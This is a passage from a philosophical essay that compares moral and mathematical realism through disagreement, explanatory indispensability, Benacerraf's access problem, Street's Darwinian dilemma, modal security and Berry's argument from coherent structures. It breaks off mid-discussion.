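Mathematics might still have better starting points than morality. Perhaps everyone who understands "There is such a number as ω + ω" believes it, whereas some people who understand "Murder is bad" do not. Clarke-Doane points out that some people reject the mathematical claim too. Field does, because he thinks there are no numbers. But error theorists reject everything in their domain, so it may be fairer to leave them out and ask whether anyone who believes in mathematical truths rejects important parts of standard mathematics.

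Several distinguished people have rejected standard mathematical principles or allowed that they can reasonably be doubted. Edward Nelson rejected mathematical induction, the principle that a property belongs to every natural number if 0 has it and if n + 1 has it whenever n does. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle on which calculus depends, that every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least one. For example, 2 and 1.5 are both upper bounds of the set of positive numbers whose squares are less than 2, since no number in the set is larger than either, and the least upper bound is the square root of 2. Weyl said that the general principle was false "on any interpretation". George Boolos considered the axiom of power set, according to which every set has a set of all its subsets. The set containing 1 and 2, for instance, has four subsets, so its power set has four members.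 Boolos found the axiom perfectly clear but did not think it unreasonable to doubt it.

Such doubts may come from philosophical theories, while the axioms seem plausible even to those who reject them. But Clarke-Doane finds that people also disagree about what is plausible. For example, standard set theory rules out sets that contain themselves. These sets seem pathological to some mathematicians, while others think excluding them is an unnatural restriction.

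None of these people doubts that 7 is prime, but Clarke-Doane also knows of no one except error theorists who denies that burning babies for fun is wrong. Both claims are too weak to support much else. Nelson could accept that 7 is prime and still reject induction, just as a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that burning babies for fun is wrong and still disagree about most of moral theory.

Some disputes concern questions that the standard axioms leave open. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, discusses the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. If the standard axioms are consistent, they do not disprove the hypothesis, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1938, or prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. Gödel and Cohen suspected it was false. Hugh Woodin, who has worked for years towards a theory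 that would settle the matter, has suspected since 2010 that it is true. Other set theorists doubt that the question has one right answer. Jonas thinks realists about mathematics can accept this last view more comfortably than realists about ethics could accept its moral counterpart.

David Enoch uses disagreement about arithmetic to defend moral realism. When two people disagree about a sum, we assume that one of them has made a mistake, and we don't take the disagreement as evidence that arithmetic has no truths. Enoch argues that moral realists may assume the same about moral disagreement. This is a fair reply to the claim that disagreement alone refutes realism. But people who disagree about a sum can usually find the mistake, which gives them a reason to assume there was one.

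### Whose disagreement counts

The dissenters Clarke-Doane names are a small group, while moral disagreement is widespread. But he argues that the relevant measure is the share of people with a view who disagree, not their number. Suppose that a million people have a view about a moral claim and 400,000 of them reject it, while only a hundred have a view about a certain axiom and 40 of them reject it. The share is 40% in both cases, and the axiom is no more self-evident just because few people have heard of it.

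Clarke-Doane thinks few mathematicians have a serious view about which axioms are true, because most of them work out what follows from axioms. Disagreement among those who do have a view is notorious. John Bell and Geoffrey Hellman wrote in 2006 that the foundations of mathematics "can easily remind one of religious, schismatic controversy".

The weak point in this comparison is deciding who counts as having a view. If mathematicians who have used the standard axioms for decades without objecting count as believing them, the share of dissenters is tiny. Clarke-Doane would not count all of these mathematicians, noting that someone could think a rival set theory of Quine's is more likely to be true and still work in the standard one because it is more intuitive. It is hard to tell from mathematicians' publications how many of them use the axioms without believing them.

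Brian Leiter compares moral philosophers with mathematicians in *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (National Humanities Center, 2010). Drawing on Nietzsche, he argues that the most embarrassing fact about moral philosophy is that in two thousand years philosophers have not agreed on any substantive basic principle. Kantians and utilitarians have refined their theories for over two centuries, but lifelong Kantians do not become utilitarians. Mathematicians from very different cultures, by contrast, agree on at least some central claims. Leiter thinks the best explanation for the disagreement in moral philosophy is that there are no moral facts. On his view, philosophers can construct a respectable-looking argument for almost any morality, because people's psychological needs differ and somebody will always find the premises attractive.

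In an earlier debate with Clarke-Doane, Leiter (2009) asked whether philosophers had resolved any basic question about right action since the 1870s, or even the 1670s. Set theorists, who started only in the late nineteenth century, seemed to have resolved many of theirs. Clarke-Doane answered that set theorists have mostly learned which axioms are consistent with each other and what follows from them. They know, for example, that the axiom of choice and its negation are each consistent with the other standard axioms, if those are consistent themselves. (According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set with exactly one member from each.) A realist also wants to know whether the axiom is true. If philosophers formalised every ethical theory and worked out its consequences, they would make the same sort of progress without learning which theory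 was true.

This seems right about most of the progress that impressed Leiter. Even so, the great majority of set theorists have settled on one set of axioms to work with, whereas moral philosophers have no comparable agreement. A realist about sets could take this agreement as a sign that the axioms are true, though it may only show that they are convenient.

Ralph Wedgwood replied in a published comment on Leiter's essay that moral philosophers agree more than Leiter allows. They argue about ultimate principles, but all think that we should normally keep our promises, refrain from lying and torture, and help people in need. Wedgwood also doubts that philosophers are very sure of the principles they defend. Someone who gives three theories probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% may reasonably spend a career defending the third while thinking it more likely false than true.

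If Wedgwood is right, ethics looks like Clarke-Doane's picture of mathematics, with more agreement about particular results than about the principles behind them. But Wedgwood goes too far in suggesting that competing moral theories disagree about almost no concrete cases except unusual ones involving runaway trolleys. Philosophers also disagree about abortion and eating meat. The mathematical disputes Clarke-Doane describes are mostly about infinite collections, far from anything people count or measure.

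Clarke-Doane thinks one difference between moral and mathematical disagreement favours ethics. Moral disagreement tends to follow people's religious and personal commitments, which can distort judgement, so a realist can attribute much of it to bias. Weyl and Boolos seem to have had no such stake in the existence of least upper bounds or power sets. Leiter would not accept this defence for disagreement among moral philosophers, who spend their lives reflecting on these questions and many of whom have no obvious material interest in the answers. But he explains their disagreement by claiming that their theories meet their psychological needs. If such needs can distort the judgement of even the most careful philosophers, we would expect them to disagree whether or not there are moral facts, so Leiter has to rely on the further claim that an explanation without moral facts is simpler.

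Gill (2019) doubts that these comparisons help ethics. *Morality is not like mathematics* examines four early modern philosophers, including John Locke and Samuel Clarke, and three contemporary ones, including Clarke-Doane. Gill accepts that ethics and mathematics are alike in some ways but thinks the differences matter more, so ethics cannot gain the standing of mathematics by analogy. In an earlier article, Gill noted that disagreement is common in advanced mathematics, since a mathematician's job is to prove or disprove what others find perplexing. Clarke-Doane thinks this is the wrong kind of disagreement, because a question that a proof can settle is only about what follows from the axioms.

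Clarke-Doane's reply preserves the analogy, but it also points to a precision that mathematicians have and moral philosophers mostly lack. Mathematicians state their axioms so precisely that people who disagree about whether the axioms are true can still agree on exactly what they imply. This does not make the axioms true, but it does mean that other mathematicians will probably catch a mistake in reasoning.

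Mathematical beliefs look less well supported when compared with scientific ones. In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023) consider the view that intuitions support mathematical axioms in the way that observations support scientific laws. They argue that the two cases differ decisively because scientists agree about the data that their laws have to fit. Scientists who disagree about a law can usually agree on what an instrument showed. Any advantage mathematics has over ethics may therefore come from its connection with observation rather than from proof or intuition.

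### The proton and the burning cat

Harman believes that ethics lacks this connection. People do make moral observations, in one sense. If you turn a corner and see some youths pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it, you see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman does not object that your moral views affect what you see, since all observation depends on what the observer already believes. Someone who knew nothing about cats or petrol would not see the scene as youths burning a cat.

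Suppose a physicist is testing a theory with a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought is evidence for the theory because the best explanation of why the physicist had it includes a proton that caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations were enough to explain the thought, whether or not a proton was there, it would not be evidence of one.

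In the case of the cat, we can explain your thought by supposing that the children are burning it, that you see them, and that you have a moral sense, which you probably owe to your upbringing. Adding that the act really is wrong seems to explain nothing more about why you had the thought. A moral principle, such as that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, may explain why the act is wrong. But the wrongness does not seem to explain anything you see or think, whereas a physical theory helps explain the physicist's thought. Harman considers the possibility that the children burn the cat because it is wrong, which would make the wrongness part of the explanation. He answers that their *belief* that it is wrong explains what they do.

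Harman then asks whether ethics is like mathematics instead. The number 12 has no more effect on our eyes than wrongness does. But scientists use mathematics to explain their observations, so there is "indirect observational evidence for mathematics". Nobody seems to use moral principles in this way.

Harman's contrast between mathematics and ethics depends on the indispensability argument, which is disputed. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane considers what would follow if that argument succeeded and Harman were right about ethics. Anyone who accepts the results of science would then have an argument for accepting mathematics, but no similar argument for accepting ethics. It would not follow that moral beliefs are unjustified, unless a belief can be justified only by showing that it helps explain our observations. Many moral realists concede that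 moral facts explain no observations, but they reject that restriction. Without it, Harman's contrast shows only that moral beliefs lack one kind of support. Mathematics that science does not need, such as the axiom of Replacement, also lacks that support.

Harman finds the restriction too strong as it stands. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, but we can have evidence for them by studying particular Americans. Moral facts could be like this if they consisted of ordinary facts about people, as facts about averages do. That would defend ethical truth, but it would make little use of the analogy with mathematics.

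### Does wickedness explain anything?

Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in 1985 that moral facts explain a great deal. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe Sturgeon's test, under which an assumption is irrelevant to explaining something if that thing would have happened even if the assumption were false. We apply the test while supposing, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would never have ordered the murder of the Jews, and we would not have thought him depraved. If the children had not been treating the cat wrongly, we would not have thought that they were.

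Sturgeon also gave historical examples, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) summarises. Midshipman Woodworth was supposed to lead the rescue of the Donner Party, a group of travellers trapped in the Sierra Nevada, but failed. Sturgeon thinks he failed partly because he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also holds that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helps to explain the growth of the movement against slavery.

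The test is less demanding than it looks. The children would have been doing nothing wrong only if they had been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and then we would not have condemned them. But the change in what they did is enough to explain the change in what we thought. By the same test, our reaction depends on whether the children were doing something that a stranger in Peru would have condemned, yet the stranger has no part in the explanation. Sturgeon also assumes that there are moral facts before applying the test. That is legitimate against someone who claims that moral facts would be irrelevant even if they existed, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether they exist.

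Some of Harman's defenders argue that the badness of slavery did not *cause* anything. Clarke-Doane thinks this misses the point, since numbers do not cause anything either and the comparison with mathematics covers explanations of any kind. He objects instead that Sturgeon's moral explanations have obvious non-moral rivals. For instance, enslaved people suffered terribly, others heard about it, and many came to believe that slavery was wrong. The only question is whether the moral explanation is better. In physics, mathematical explanations usually have no attractive non-mathematical rivals.

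Roberts, in *Explanatory Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics and Philosophy of Mathematics*, uses a mathematical example to try to show why some evaluative explanations are better than their rivals. If you throw a handful of sticks into the air with a lot of spin and photograph them as they fall, more of them will be close to horizontal than close to vertical. In principle we could explain this by the forces acting on each stick, but that explanation wouldn't apply to the next throw, which will show the same pattern. Geometry explains both throws. There are many more ways of being nearly horizontal, because a horizontal stick can point in any compass direction while a vertical one can only point up or down.

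Suppose Donald shouts "This is utter rubbish" during a visiting speaker's talk, and the audience is embarrassed and annoyed. We could explain their reaction by describing exactly what Donald did, without calling it rude, but that description wouldn't cover the other words or gestures that would have caused the same reaction. "Donald was rude" covers all these cases, as geometry covers every throw. So we should believe in rudeness for the same reason we should believe in geometrical facts.

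A critic can grant that we need the word "rude" and still deny that it refers to a special evaluative property. Almost everyone agrees that two situations cannot differ in how rude someone was without differing in some other way. So we could in principle list every possible rude act, describing each one and the whole world around it without evaluative terms. An act is rude exactly when it matches an item on the list. Perhaps "rude" is just a convenient label for the list, much as Melia thinks numbers are just a convenient way of describing physical things.

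Roberts answers that the list explains nothing, because each item includes the whole state of the world without identifying the details that embarrassed the audience. Roberts borrows this strategy from Mark Colyvan's answer to Melia. A storyteller may take back a detail, but if Tolkien had taken back the hobbits at the end of *The Lord of the Rings*, readers would have wanted to know what the story was without them. Similarly, critics of evaluative explanation need to state what rude acts have in common without using evaluative terms. They may insist that the acts must share some such feature, or nobody could learn the word "rude" from a few examples and apply it to new ones. Roberts replies that the common feature may simply be that the acts are rude.

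This is a good answer to the critic with the list, but Harman has a better rival explanation, which is that the audience was embarrassed because they *thought* Donald was rude. This is as general as Roberts's explanation and covers more cases. If Donald had politely praised the talk in a language that sounded like swearing, the audience would have been just as embarrassed, and if he had insulted the speaker in a language nobody knew, they might not have been embarrassed at all. Roberts could say that people usually think someone is rude because he is, just as the physicist thinks there is a proton because there is one. But rudeness depends heavily on local customs, and Harman could explain the audience's belief by the customs they had learned.

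Roberts does not present the argument as a direct reply to Harman, and assumes that properties such as rudeness and cowardice are thoroughly evaluative. Even if that is right, much more is needed to establish truths about what we ought to do. Someone could agree that Donald was rude and still think that the speaker deserved it.

### Do we need moral truths in order to decide?

*Explanation in Ethics and Mathematics* (2016), a collection edited by Uri Leibowitz and Neil Sinclair, treats Quine and Putnam's defence of mathematics, Sturgeon's of moral facts and one by Enoch as versions of a single strategy. Enoch is suspicious of moral explanations, as Roberts notes, and argues that we need normative truths for something else. The argument, from *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), runs roughly as follows:

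1. We may believe in protons because we need them to explain what we observe, and trying to explain things is a project that we cannot reasonably give up.
2. Deliberating, or trying to work out what to do, is also a project that we cannot reasonably give up.
3. We need normative truths in order to deliberate.
4. So we may believe in normative truths.

An example makes the third step easier to accept. Someone wondering whether to leave a job to look after a sick parent is trying to find the right answer, or at least a better one. Someone choosing between two identical tins of soup has nothing to find out, and any choice will do. If the person with the sick parent became convinced that there was no more reason to choose one option than another, they would have nothing left to think about.

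Critics doubt that our needing normative truths for deliberation is evidence that they exist. We need a proton to explain the vapour trail, and that is evidence of a proton because the trail would be much less likely without one. But people would have to make decisions whether or not there were normative truths, so the need to decide is not evidence of such truths. Similarly, a patient may need to believe in a recovery to get through an illness, but this doesn't make recovery any more likely. Deliberation also seems to require only that people *believe* in normative truths. If there are no protons, an explanation that includes them is false and so fails, whereas people who believe in normative truths can still weigh up their options and decide even if no such truths exist.

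Enoch responds by asking what entitles us to believe the best explanation of anything. Pointing to the many successful predictions that such explanations have led to would be circular, because treating those successes as a sign that the explanations are true is itself an inference to the best explanation. Enoch thinks we are entitled to the method because we cannot reasonably stop explaining things, and if that is enough for explanation, it should be enough for deliberation. A critic can accept that nobody has a non-circular defence of the method and still reject Enoch's, because being unable to give up a practice may excuse someone for continuing it but does not seem to make its results more likely to be true.

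Clarke-Doane raises a doubt about the third step in a 2024 paper. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning, that we can help, and that the child will die if we don't, but we don't need to know that helping would be good. Enoch could respond that the danger matters to our decision only if it is a reason to help, so anyone who takes it into account already relies on a normative truth. In Clarke-Doane's model, people take the danger into account and then decide to help without relying on such a truth. Their decision is an action rather than a discovery. If people can deliberate this way, normative truths are not indispensable to deliberation.

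Even if Enoch's argument succeeds, it would support normative truths in general. A person could deliberate carefully using only beliefs about their own interests, so it would take a further argument to show that some of the truths we need are moral.

### Where mathematics ends and physics begins

Paul Horwich accepts many of Clarke-Doane's criticisms of Harman but still thinks that mathematical beliefs have better support. In his view, the role of mathematics in the best scientific explanations justifies ordinary mathematical beliefs, while nobody has established any standards for justifying ethical ones. He suspects that this is because ethical truth has no practical importance, since ethical beliefs affect people's lives in the same way whether they are true or false.

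According to Clarke-Doane, Horwich thinks a theory's success supports the mathematics in it only if scientists use that mathematics in their best explanation and we understand it as being about physical things. The curved geometry in Einstein's theory of gravity qualifies if we take it as a description of spacetime. This requirement helps answer Sober's objection that experiments cannot support mathematics that all the competing theories share, because a flat spacetime is a real competitor to a curved one, and Eddington's photographs of the stars could count against the flat one.

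Clarke-Doane replies that Horwich needs a useful distinction between mathematical and physical things, and that modern physics does not supply one. In the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them, every point of spacetime has further "internal" spaces attached to it. No one could travel through these spaces. One of them has directions labelled red, green and blue (unrelated to ordinary colours), and physicists can choose at each point which direction gets which label. Particles curve these spaces, and the curvature in turn affects the particles.

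It is hard to decide whether internal spaces are physical. They affect particles, which suggests they are. But Clarke-Doane sees no reason to think our knowledge of them is less puzzling than our knowledge of numbers. If we count them as physical, a belief is not easier to justify just because it is about physical things. If we count them as mathematical, Horwich's requirement excludes some of the best-tested physics.

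This is a serious problem for Horwich's requirement, but it does less to bring ethics closer to mathematics. However we classify internal spaces, physicists use them to explain what detectors record, and nobody has found a similar use for the wrongness of lying. Horwich could therefore drop the requirement and fall back on Harman's contrast, that scientists need geometry but not ethics. He would then have to explain, without relying on the distinction between mathematical and physical things, how an experiment can support the mathematics that scientists use to interpret it.

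## How can anyone know truths about things that have no effect on them?

Even if mathematical beliefs have better support than moral ones, both face a further problem, which philosophers call the access problem. Numbers do not reflect light or leave traces in a detector, and on many realist views wrongness has no effects either. It is hard to see how anyone's beliefs about such things could be right except by luck.

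### Cities and perfect numbers

Paul Benacerraf raised the problem for mathematics in 1973, with a pair of sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

"Mathematical Truth" (Benacerraf 1973) compares two sentences, "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The sentences have the same grammar, so the natural view is that they are true in the same way. The first is true because there are cities such as London, Rome and Cairo, and the second because there are numbers such as 28, 496 and 8,128. But most people who believe in numbers think of them as outside space and time and causing nothing. Benacerraf also held that to know a truth, a person must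 have some causal connection with the things it is about. You know that you are holding a truffle because it affects your eyes and hands. Each of these two views seems reasonable, but if numbers cause nothing, the views together imply that nobody knows anything about perfect numbers.

One could avoid this by saying that a mathematical sentence is true if people can prove it from accepted axioms. That makes mathematical knowledge easy to understand, since people can check proofs. But it no longer explains why the sentence about perfect numbers is true in the same sense as the one about cities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, Benacerraf thought that nearly every account of mathematical truth fails either to treat mathematical sentences as true in the same sense as other sentences or to explain how people know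 them, and he hoped that somebody would find one that did both.

Most philosophers now reject the causal requirement. People know that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise has not yet affected anyone. Alvin Goldman, who proposed a causal theory of knowledge in 1967, meant it to cover only empirical knowledge. David Lewis thought mathematics would refute the theory if it were offered as an account of all knowledge.

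In 1989, Field restated the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. He grants for the sake of argument that numbers exist, that mathematicians' beliefs about them are mostly true, and that there may be good reasons for those beliefs. Mathematicians would then be remarkably reliable, and something ought to explain why. Proof explains part of this reliability, because whatever follows from true axioms is true, but it doesn't explain why mathematicians accept true axioms. Field argues that if this appears impossible in principle to explain, that tends to undermine the beliefs, whatever reasons there were for them.

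The principle is plausible in ordinary cases. Suppose a man in Ohio has firm beliefs about what a school in northern Norway serves for lunch each day. If he became convinced that he had never had any information about the school, and that nothing else would explain it if he were right, he should stop trusting these beliefs, however natural they felt. Field thinks we can explain why mathematicians' axioms are *consistent*, since they revise their axioms when they find contradictions. But most realists think many consistent theories are false.

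Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, notes that Field does not require anyone to have the explanation already. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before they knew how eyes work. Field's argument applies to any truths that are independent of us and do not affect us, whether or not they involve peculiar objects. A moral realist therefore cannot escape it by saying, as relaxed realists do, that ethical truths need no special objects. If moral truths affect nothing, we still need to know why our moral beliefs would match them.

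### Street's dilemma

The best-known moral version of the problem adds an account of where moral beliefs come from. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has influenced these beliefs enormously. People almost everywhere think that they have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that they have a reason to return good treatment. Hardly anyone thinks that altruism deserves punishment. A creature that saw a cliff's danger as a reason to jump would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel some pull towards helping those that have groomed them or shared food. Street claims only that our ancestors inherited the simpler tendencies behind moral beliefs, not the beliefs themselves.

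Street asks realists, who think that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, how these truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our moral beliefs. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our moral beliefs in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those beliefs had ended up correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course.

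Realists could say instead that ancestors who grasped the moral truth had more surviving children. Street thinks this is bad science, because parents who look after their children have more descendants whether or not looking after children is good. Adding that it is good explains nothing further. Street concludes that we should give up realism. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, whatever shaped our attitudes also shaped the truth, so we should expect the two to fit.

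The biology is speculative, as Street admits. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the hypotheses that Street and another leading debunker, Richard Joyce, rely on. But the problem would remain even if people got their moral beliefs entirely from their parents and their culture, because that explanation would not involve moral truths either.

### Two lions

Joyce accepts that something would be wrong with his argument against moral beliefs if it also showed that nobody is justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks that the argument does not undermine mathematical beliefs in this way, because we cannot understand how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors to reproduce unless we assume that it is true.

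Clarke-Doane argued in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that evolution poses the same challenge for both subjects. *Debunking Arguments* illustrates this with two creatures hiding behind some bushes. There is one lion to the left and one to the right. The creature that believes that 1 + 1 = 2 stays hidden, while the one that believes that 1 + 1 = 0 walks out and gets eaten. The first creature's belief kept it safe because there was a lion on the left and a different lion on the right, not because it was right about numbers. We can describe the lions without mentioning numbers, as with the apples and oranges, and they would be there even if Field is right that there are no numbers.

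Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong object that a truth about lions explains only what happened with lions. The belief that 1 + 1 = 2 must also have helped with cliffs and rivals, and arithmetic seems to explain why it helped in general. Clarke-Doane suggests replacing arithmetic in this explanation with a logical truth about all properties: for any F, G and H, if exactly one F is G, exactly one F is H, and nothing is both G and H, then exactly two Fs are G or H. Knowledge of such general logical truths may be as puzzling as knowledge of arithmetic, so Clarke-Doane also suggests using just the pattern, each instance of which is a truth of ordinary logic. That seems enough here, because facts about particular lions or cliffs explain each case in which the belief saved an ancestor.

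The lion example answers Joyce only if our knowledge of logic is easier to explain than our knowledge of arithmetic, since the explanation uses logic throughout. Logical truths do appear in the explanation of our logical beliefs. Similarly, Mark Steiner said in 1973 that any scientific theory that explained why we believe the axioms of arithmetic would itself contain those axioms. Clarke-Doane replies that this may help to justify the beliefs but does not explain why they are reliable. Every logical truth follows from any statement at all, so if a student believes a logical truth only because of a misprint in a textbook, the account of the misprint implies that truth, even though the student was right only by luck.

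### Could we easily have been wrong?

If it is not enough for the truth to appear in the explanation, it is unclear what else an explanation of our reliability would have to show. Clarke-Doane considers two possibilities, that our beliefs are safe and that they are sensitive. A belief is safe if we could not easily have had a false one using the same method. It is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false. A correct guess about a coin toss is not safe. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives a correct reading in a 20-degree room, but the reading is not sensitive, because it would have been the same if the room had been colder.

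Joyce sometimes seems to object that our moral judgements are not sensitive to moral truth. He imagines one world with genuine moral requirements and another without any, and says that natural selection would produce the same moral judgements in both. But most philosophers think basic moral principles are necessary if they are true at all. Whether someone was cruel yesterday depends on what they did, but it does not seem that cruelty could have been fine. If these philosophers are right, at most one of Joyce's two worlds is possible.

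On the standard theory, "If A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A holds in no possible world, the sentence is trivially true. For example, 7 is prime in every possible world, so "If 7 had not been prime, we would not have believed that it was" is trivially true, and our belief that 7 is prime is sensitive. But it would be sensitive even if we had formed it by tossing a coin, so the sensitivity test can't show how well people form beliefs in necessary truths.

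One could abandon the standard theory. Field points out that we seem able to say what would follow if the axiom of choice were false. Perhaps we can also say that if the mathematical truths had been different, our mathematical beliefs would have been the same. Clarke-Doane objects that the same reasoning applies to cars. Some philosophers believe that there are no cars, only atoms arranged in the shape of cars. Most of us think they are necessarily wrong. But if they had been right, the streets would have looked the same, and we would still have believed in cars. If this doesn't undermine our belief in cars, it is unclear why the parallel claim should undermine beliefs about numbers or wrongness.

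Safety is more informative, because a belief in a necessary truth is unsafe if we might easily have believed something else. Here evolution seems to help the realist. Suppose selection was so strong that our ancestors were bound to think parents should care for their children. Then we could not easily have thought otherwise, so if the belief is necessarily true, it is also safe. The match between belief and truth would then be no coincidence in the sense of being improbable, since neither could easily have been different. As Clarke-Doane remarks, an evolutionary argument against a set of beliefs may be a sign that they are safe.

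This would protect only the beliefs that evolution made inevitable. People's views about eating meat depend a good deal on where they grew up, so they could easily have had different ones. A realist has to hope that careful reasoning from the inevitable beliefs leads to the truth about the rest. Mathematicians are in a similar position, since evolution may have given us beliefs about small collections but is unlikely to have given us beliefs about infinite sets.

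Clarke-Doane then proposes a general principle, Modal Security, according to which information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. If the principle is right and the evolutionary story raises no such doubt, that story does not undermine our moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras have since defended the principle against several possible counterexamples in *Modal Security* (2020).

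One apparent counterexample, from the 2016 paper, involves a machine that sorts sentences into logically valid and invalid ones. We believe the machine when it labels five sentences valid, but then learn that it was stuck. If the five sentences are valid, they could not have been invalid, and a stuck machine could not easily have given any other result, so the verdicts seem to be both sensitive and safe. Yet we should obviously stop relying on them. Clarke-Doane answers that the machine could easily have been given an invalid sentence, which it would also have labeled valid, so we could easily have had false beliefs of this kind.

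That seems the right diagnosis of the machine, but it gives Street and Joyce a possible objection. Darwin suggested that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Natural selection would then have given them what we regard as a false moral belief, much as the stuck machine would have mislabelled an invalid sentence. A realist can reply that such people are too unlike us to count, whereas the machine was likely to encounter an invalid sentence, but nobody has a precise test for when people are too unlike us.

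Anyone who starts by assuming that their beliefs are true can also easily argue that those beliefs are safe and sensitive. Clarke-Doane accepts that a religious believer could argue in the same way that theological truths are necessary and that the believer could not easily have held different theological views. This argument shows that a critic who grants that a set of beliefs is true and justified may then find it hard to undermine them, but it does not show that the theology is true, or even justified.

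### Low pressure and survival

Enoch tries to explain the match itself in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. A barometer falls before a storm although neither causes the other, because low air pressure is responsible for both. Philosophers call Enoch's proposal a third-factor explanation because it has the same shape:

1. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards believing that survival, and whatever promotes it, is good.
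2. Survival is at least somewhat good.
3. So natural selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that were often true.

On this account, our ancestors' moral beliefs were roughly correct because selection favours survival, which is also good. The moral truths did not affect our ancestors, and their beliefs did not make anything good. People could later improve these beliefs by reasoning.

Critics, including Street, object that the second line is itself a moral claim, and the question is whether we have any reason to trust our moral claims. Realists can answer that scientists use biology and optics to explain why our eyes are reliable, and the evidence for biology and optics comes from people's eyes. Clarke-Doane thinks such explanations give our perceptual beliefs a kind of security, although they would not convince anyone who suspected that we were all dreaming. Field grants the realist's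 beliefs at the start, so on his terms Enoch may use the second line.

Optics can show that our eyes mislead us, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. It is hard to see how Enoch's form of explanation could show that our moral beliefs are mistaken. People who lived like hive bees could say that selection pushed them towards believing that killing one's brothers is good, that it *is* good, and that their moral beliefs are therefore often true. Each side would reject the other's second claim. Enoch shows how moral beliefs could be reliable if realism is true, which is what Field asked for, but he gives us no reason to think that ours are the reliable ones.

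A similar explanation works somewhat better for arithmetic. Selection favoured creatures that were right about how many lions there were, and arithmetical truths, if there are any, agree with such facts. This explanation also assumes that sums match what we get by counting, but it does not assume the answer to any particular sum. Creatures who believed that 1 + 1 = 0 and accepted the link with counting would discover their mistake when they met the lions, whereas the bee-like people have nothing comparable to check their beliefs against. This advantage does not extend to sets that are too large for anybody to count.

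### The numbers without 17

Berry, in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, argues for a more general difference, which would also cover higher mathematics. Mathematicians have a freedom that moral realists do not allow in ethics, so they need much less luck.

Berry's example is a structure made up of all the natural numbers except 17. We can define addition in it to give 13 whenever the result would have been 17. Then 8 + 9 = 13, so (8 + 9) + 1 is 14, while 8 + (9 + 1) is still 18. Someone who studied this structure and said that moving the brackets can change a sum would be right about it, and would not be making a mistake about our numbers. The structure is probably not very interesting, but there is nothing else wrong with it.

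Berry calls a description coherent if it is logically possible for things to be that way. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If mathematicians describe almost any coherent structure, there are truths about it, and these are as good as the truths about any other.
2. Whatever follows logically from the description is true of the structure.
3. So if people can tell which descriptions are coherent and what follows from them, their mathematical beliefs will be reliable.
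4. Many moral outlooks are coherent, but according to moral realists almost all of them are wrong.
5. So the ability to recognise what is coherent would not make anyone's moral beliefs reliable.

The fourth step depends on how moral realists understand disagreement. Suppose that people on a distant planet use "permissible" to guide their actions, blame one another and make amends as we do, but apply it to different actions because their feelings differ slightly from ours. Realists will say that they and we disagree and that at most one side is right, unlike two people who argue about whether "the coin" is heavy when each means the coin in their own pocket, an example Berry takes from Gottlob Frege. A philosopher could say instead that "permissible" works like "edible", so that creatures with different feelings are right about what is permissible in their sense, as creatures with different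 stomachs are right about what is edible for them. That would solve the access problem much as in mathematics, but it is no longer the kind of moral realism that created the problem.

Mathematicians can choose which structure to study, but they can't decide what is true of it. Berry wants there to be a fact about whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, whether or not anyone could prove it. The description therefore has to pick out the ordinary numbers and exclude nonstandard models, which contain additional "numbers". Berry uses a strong version of mathematical induction that applies to every collection of numbers, including those that no formula describes, so only one structure fits the description. As a result, given Gödel's first theorem, "coherent" has to mean more than that nobody could derive a contradiction.

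The first step also needs a restriction, because "There are exactly four things" and "There are exactly five things" are each coherent but cannot both be true. Berry's solution is to require descriptions of a mathematical structure to be only about the objects in that structure, as they usually are in pure mathematics.

### Nine sundaes

So far, Berry has replaced one access problem with another, because facts about what is coherent do not act on our senses either. Baras (2016) reports that Joshua Schechter thinks Field's argument threatens even our knowledge of logic. Berry accepts that an explanation is needed and sketches one that starts with people who can describe the things around them but know almost nothing about what is logically possible.

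These people can learn that some things are possible from the fact that they happen. Suppose someone wonders whether three relations could hold among a group of people in a certain complicated pattern. If friendship, being a nephew and having served in the army together hold in that pattern among the Swedish royal family, then the pattern is possible.

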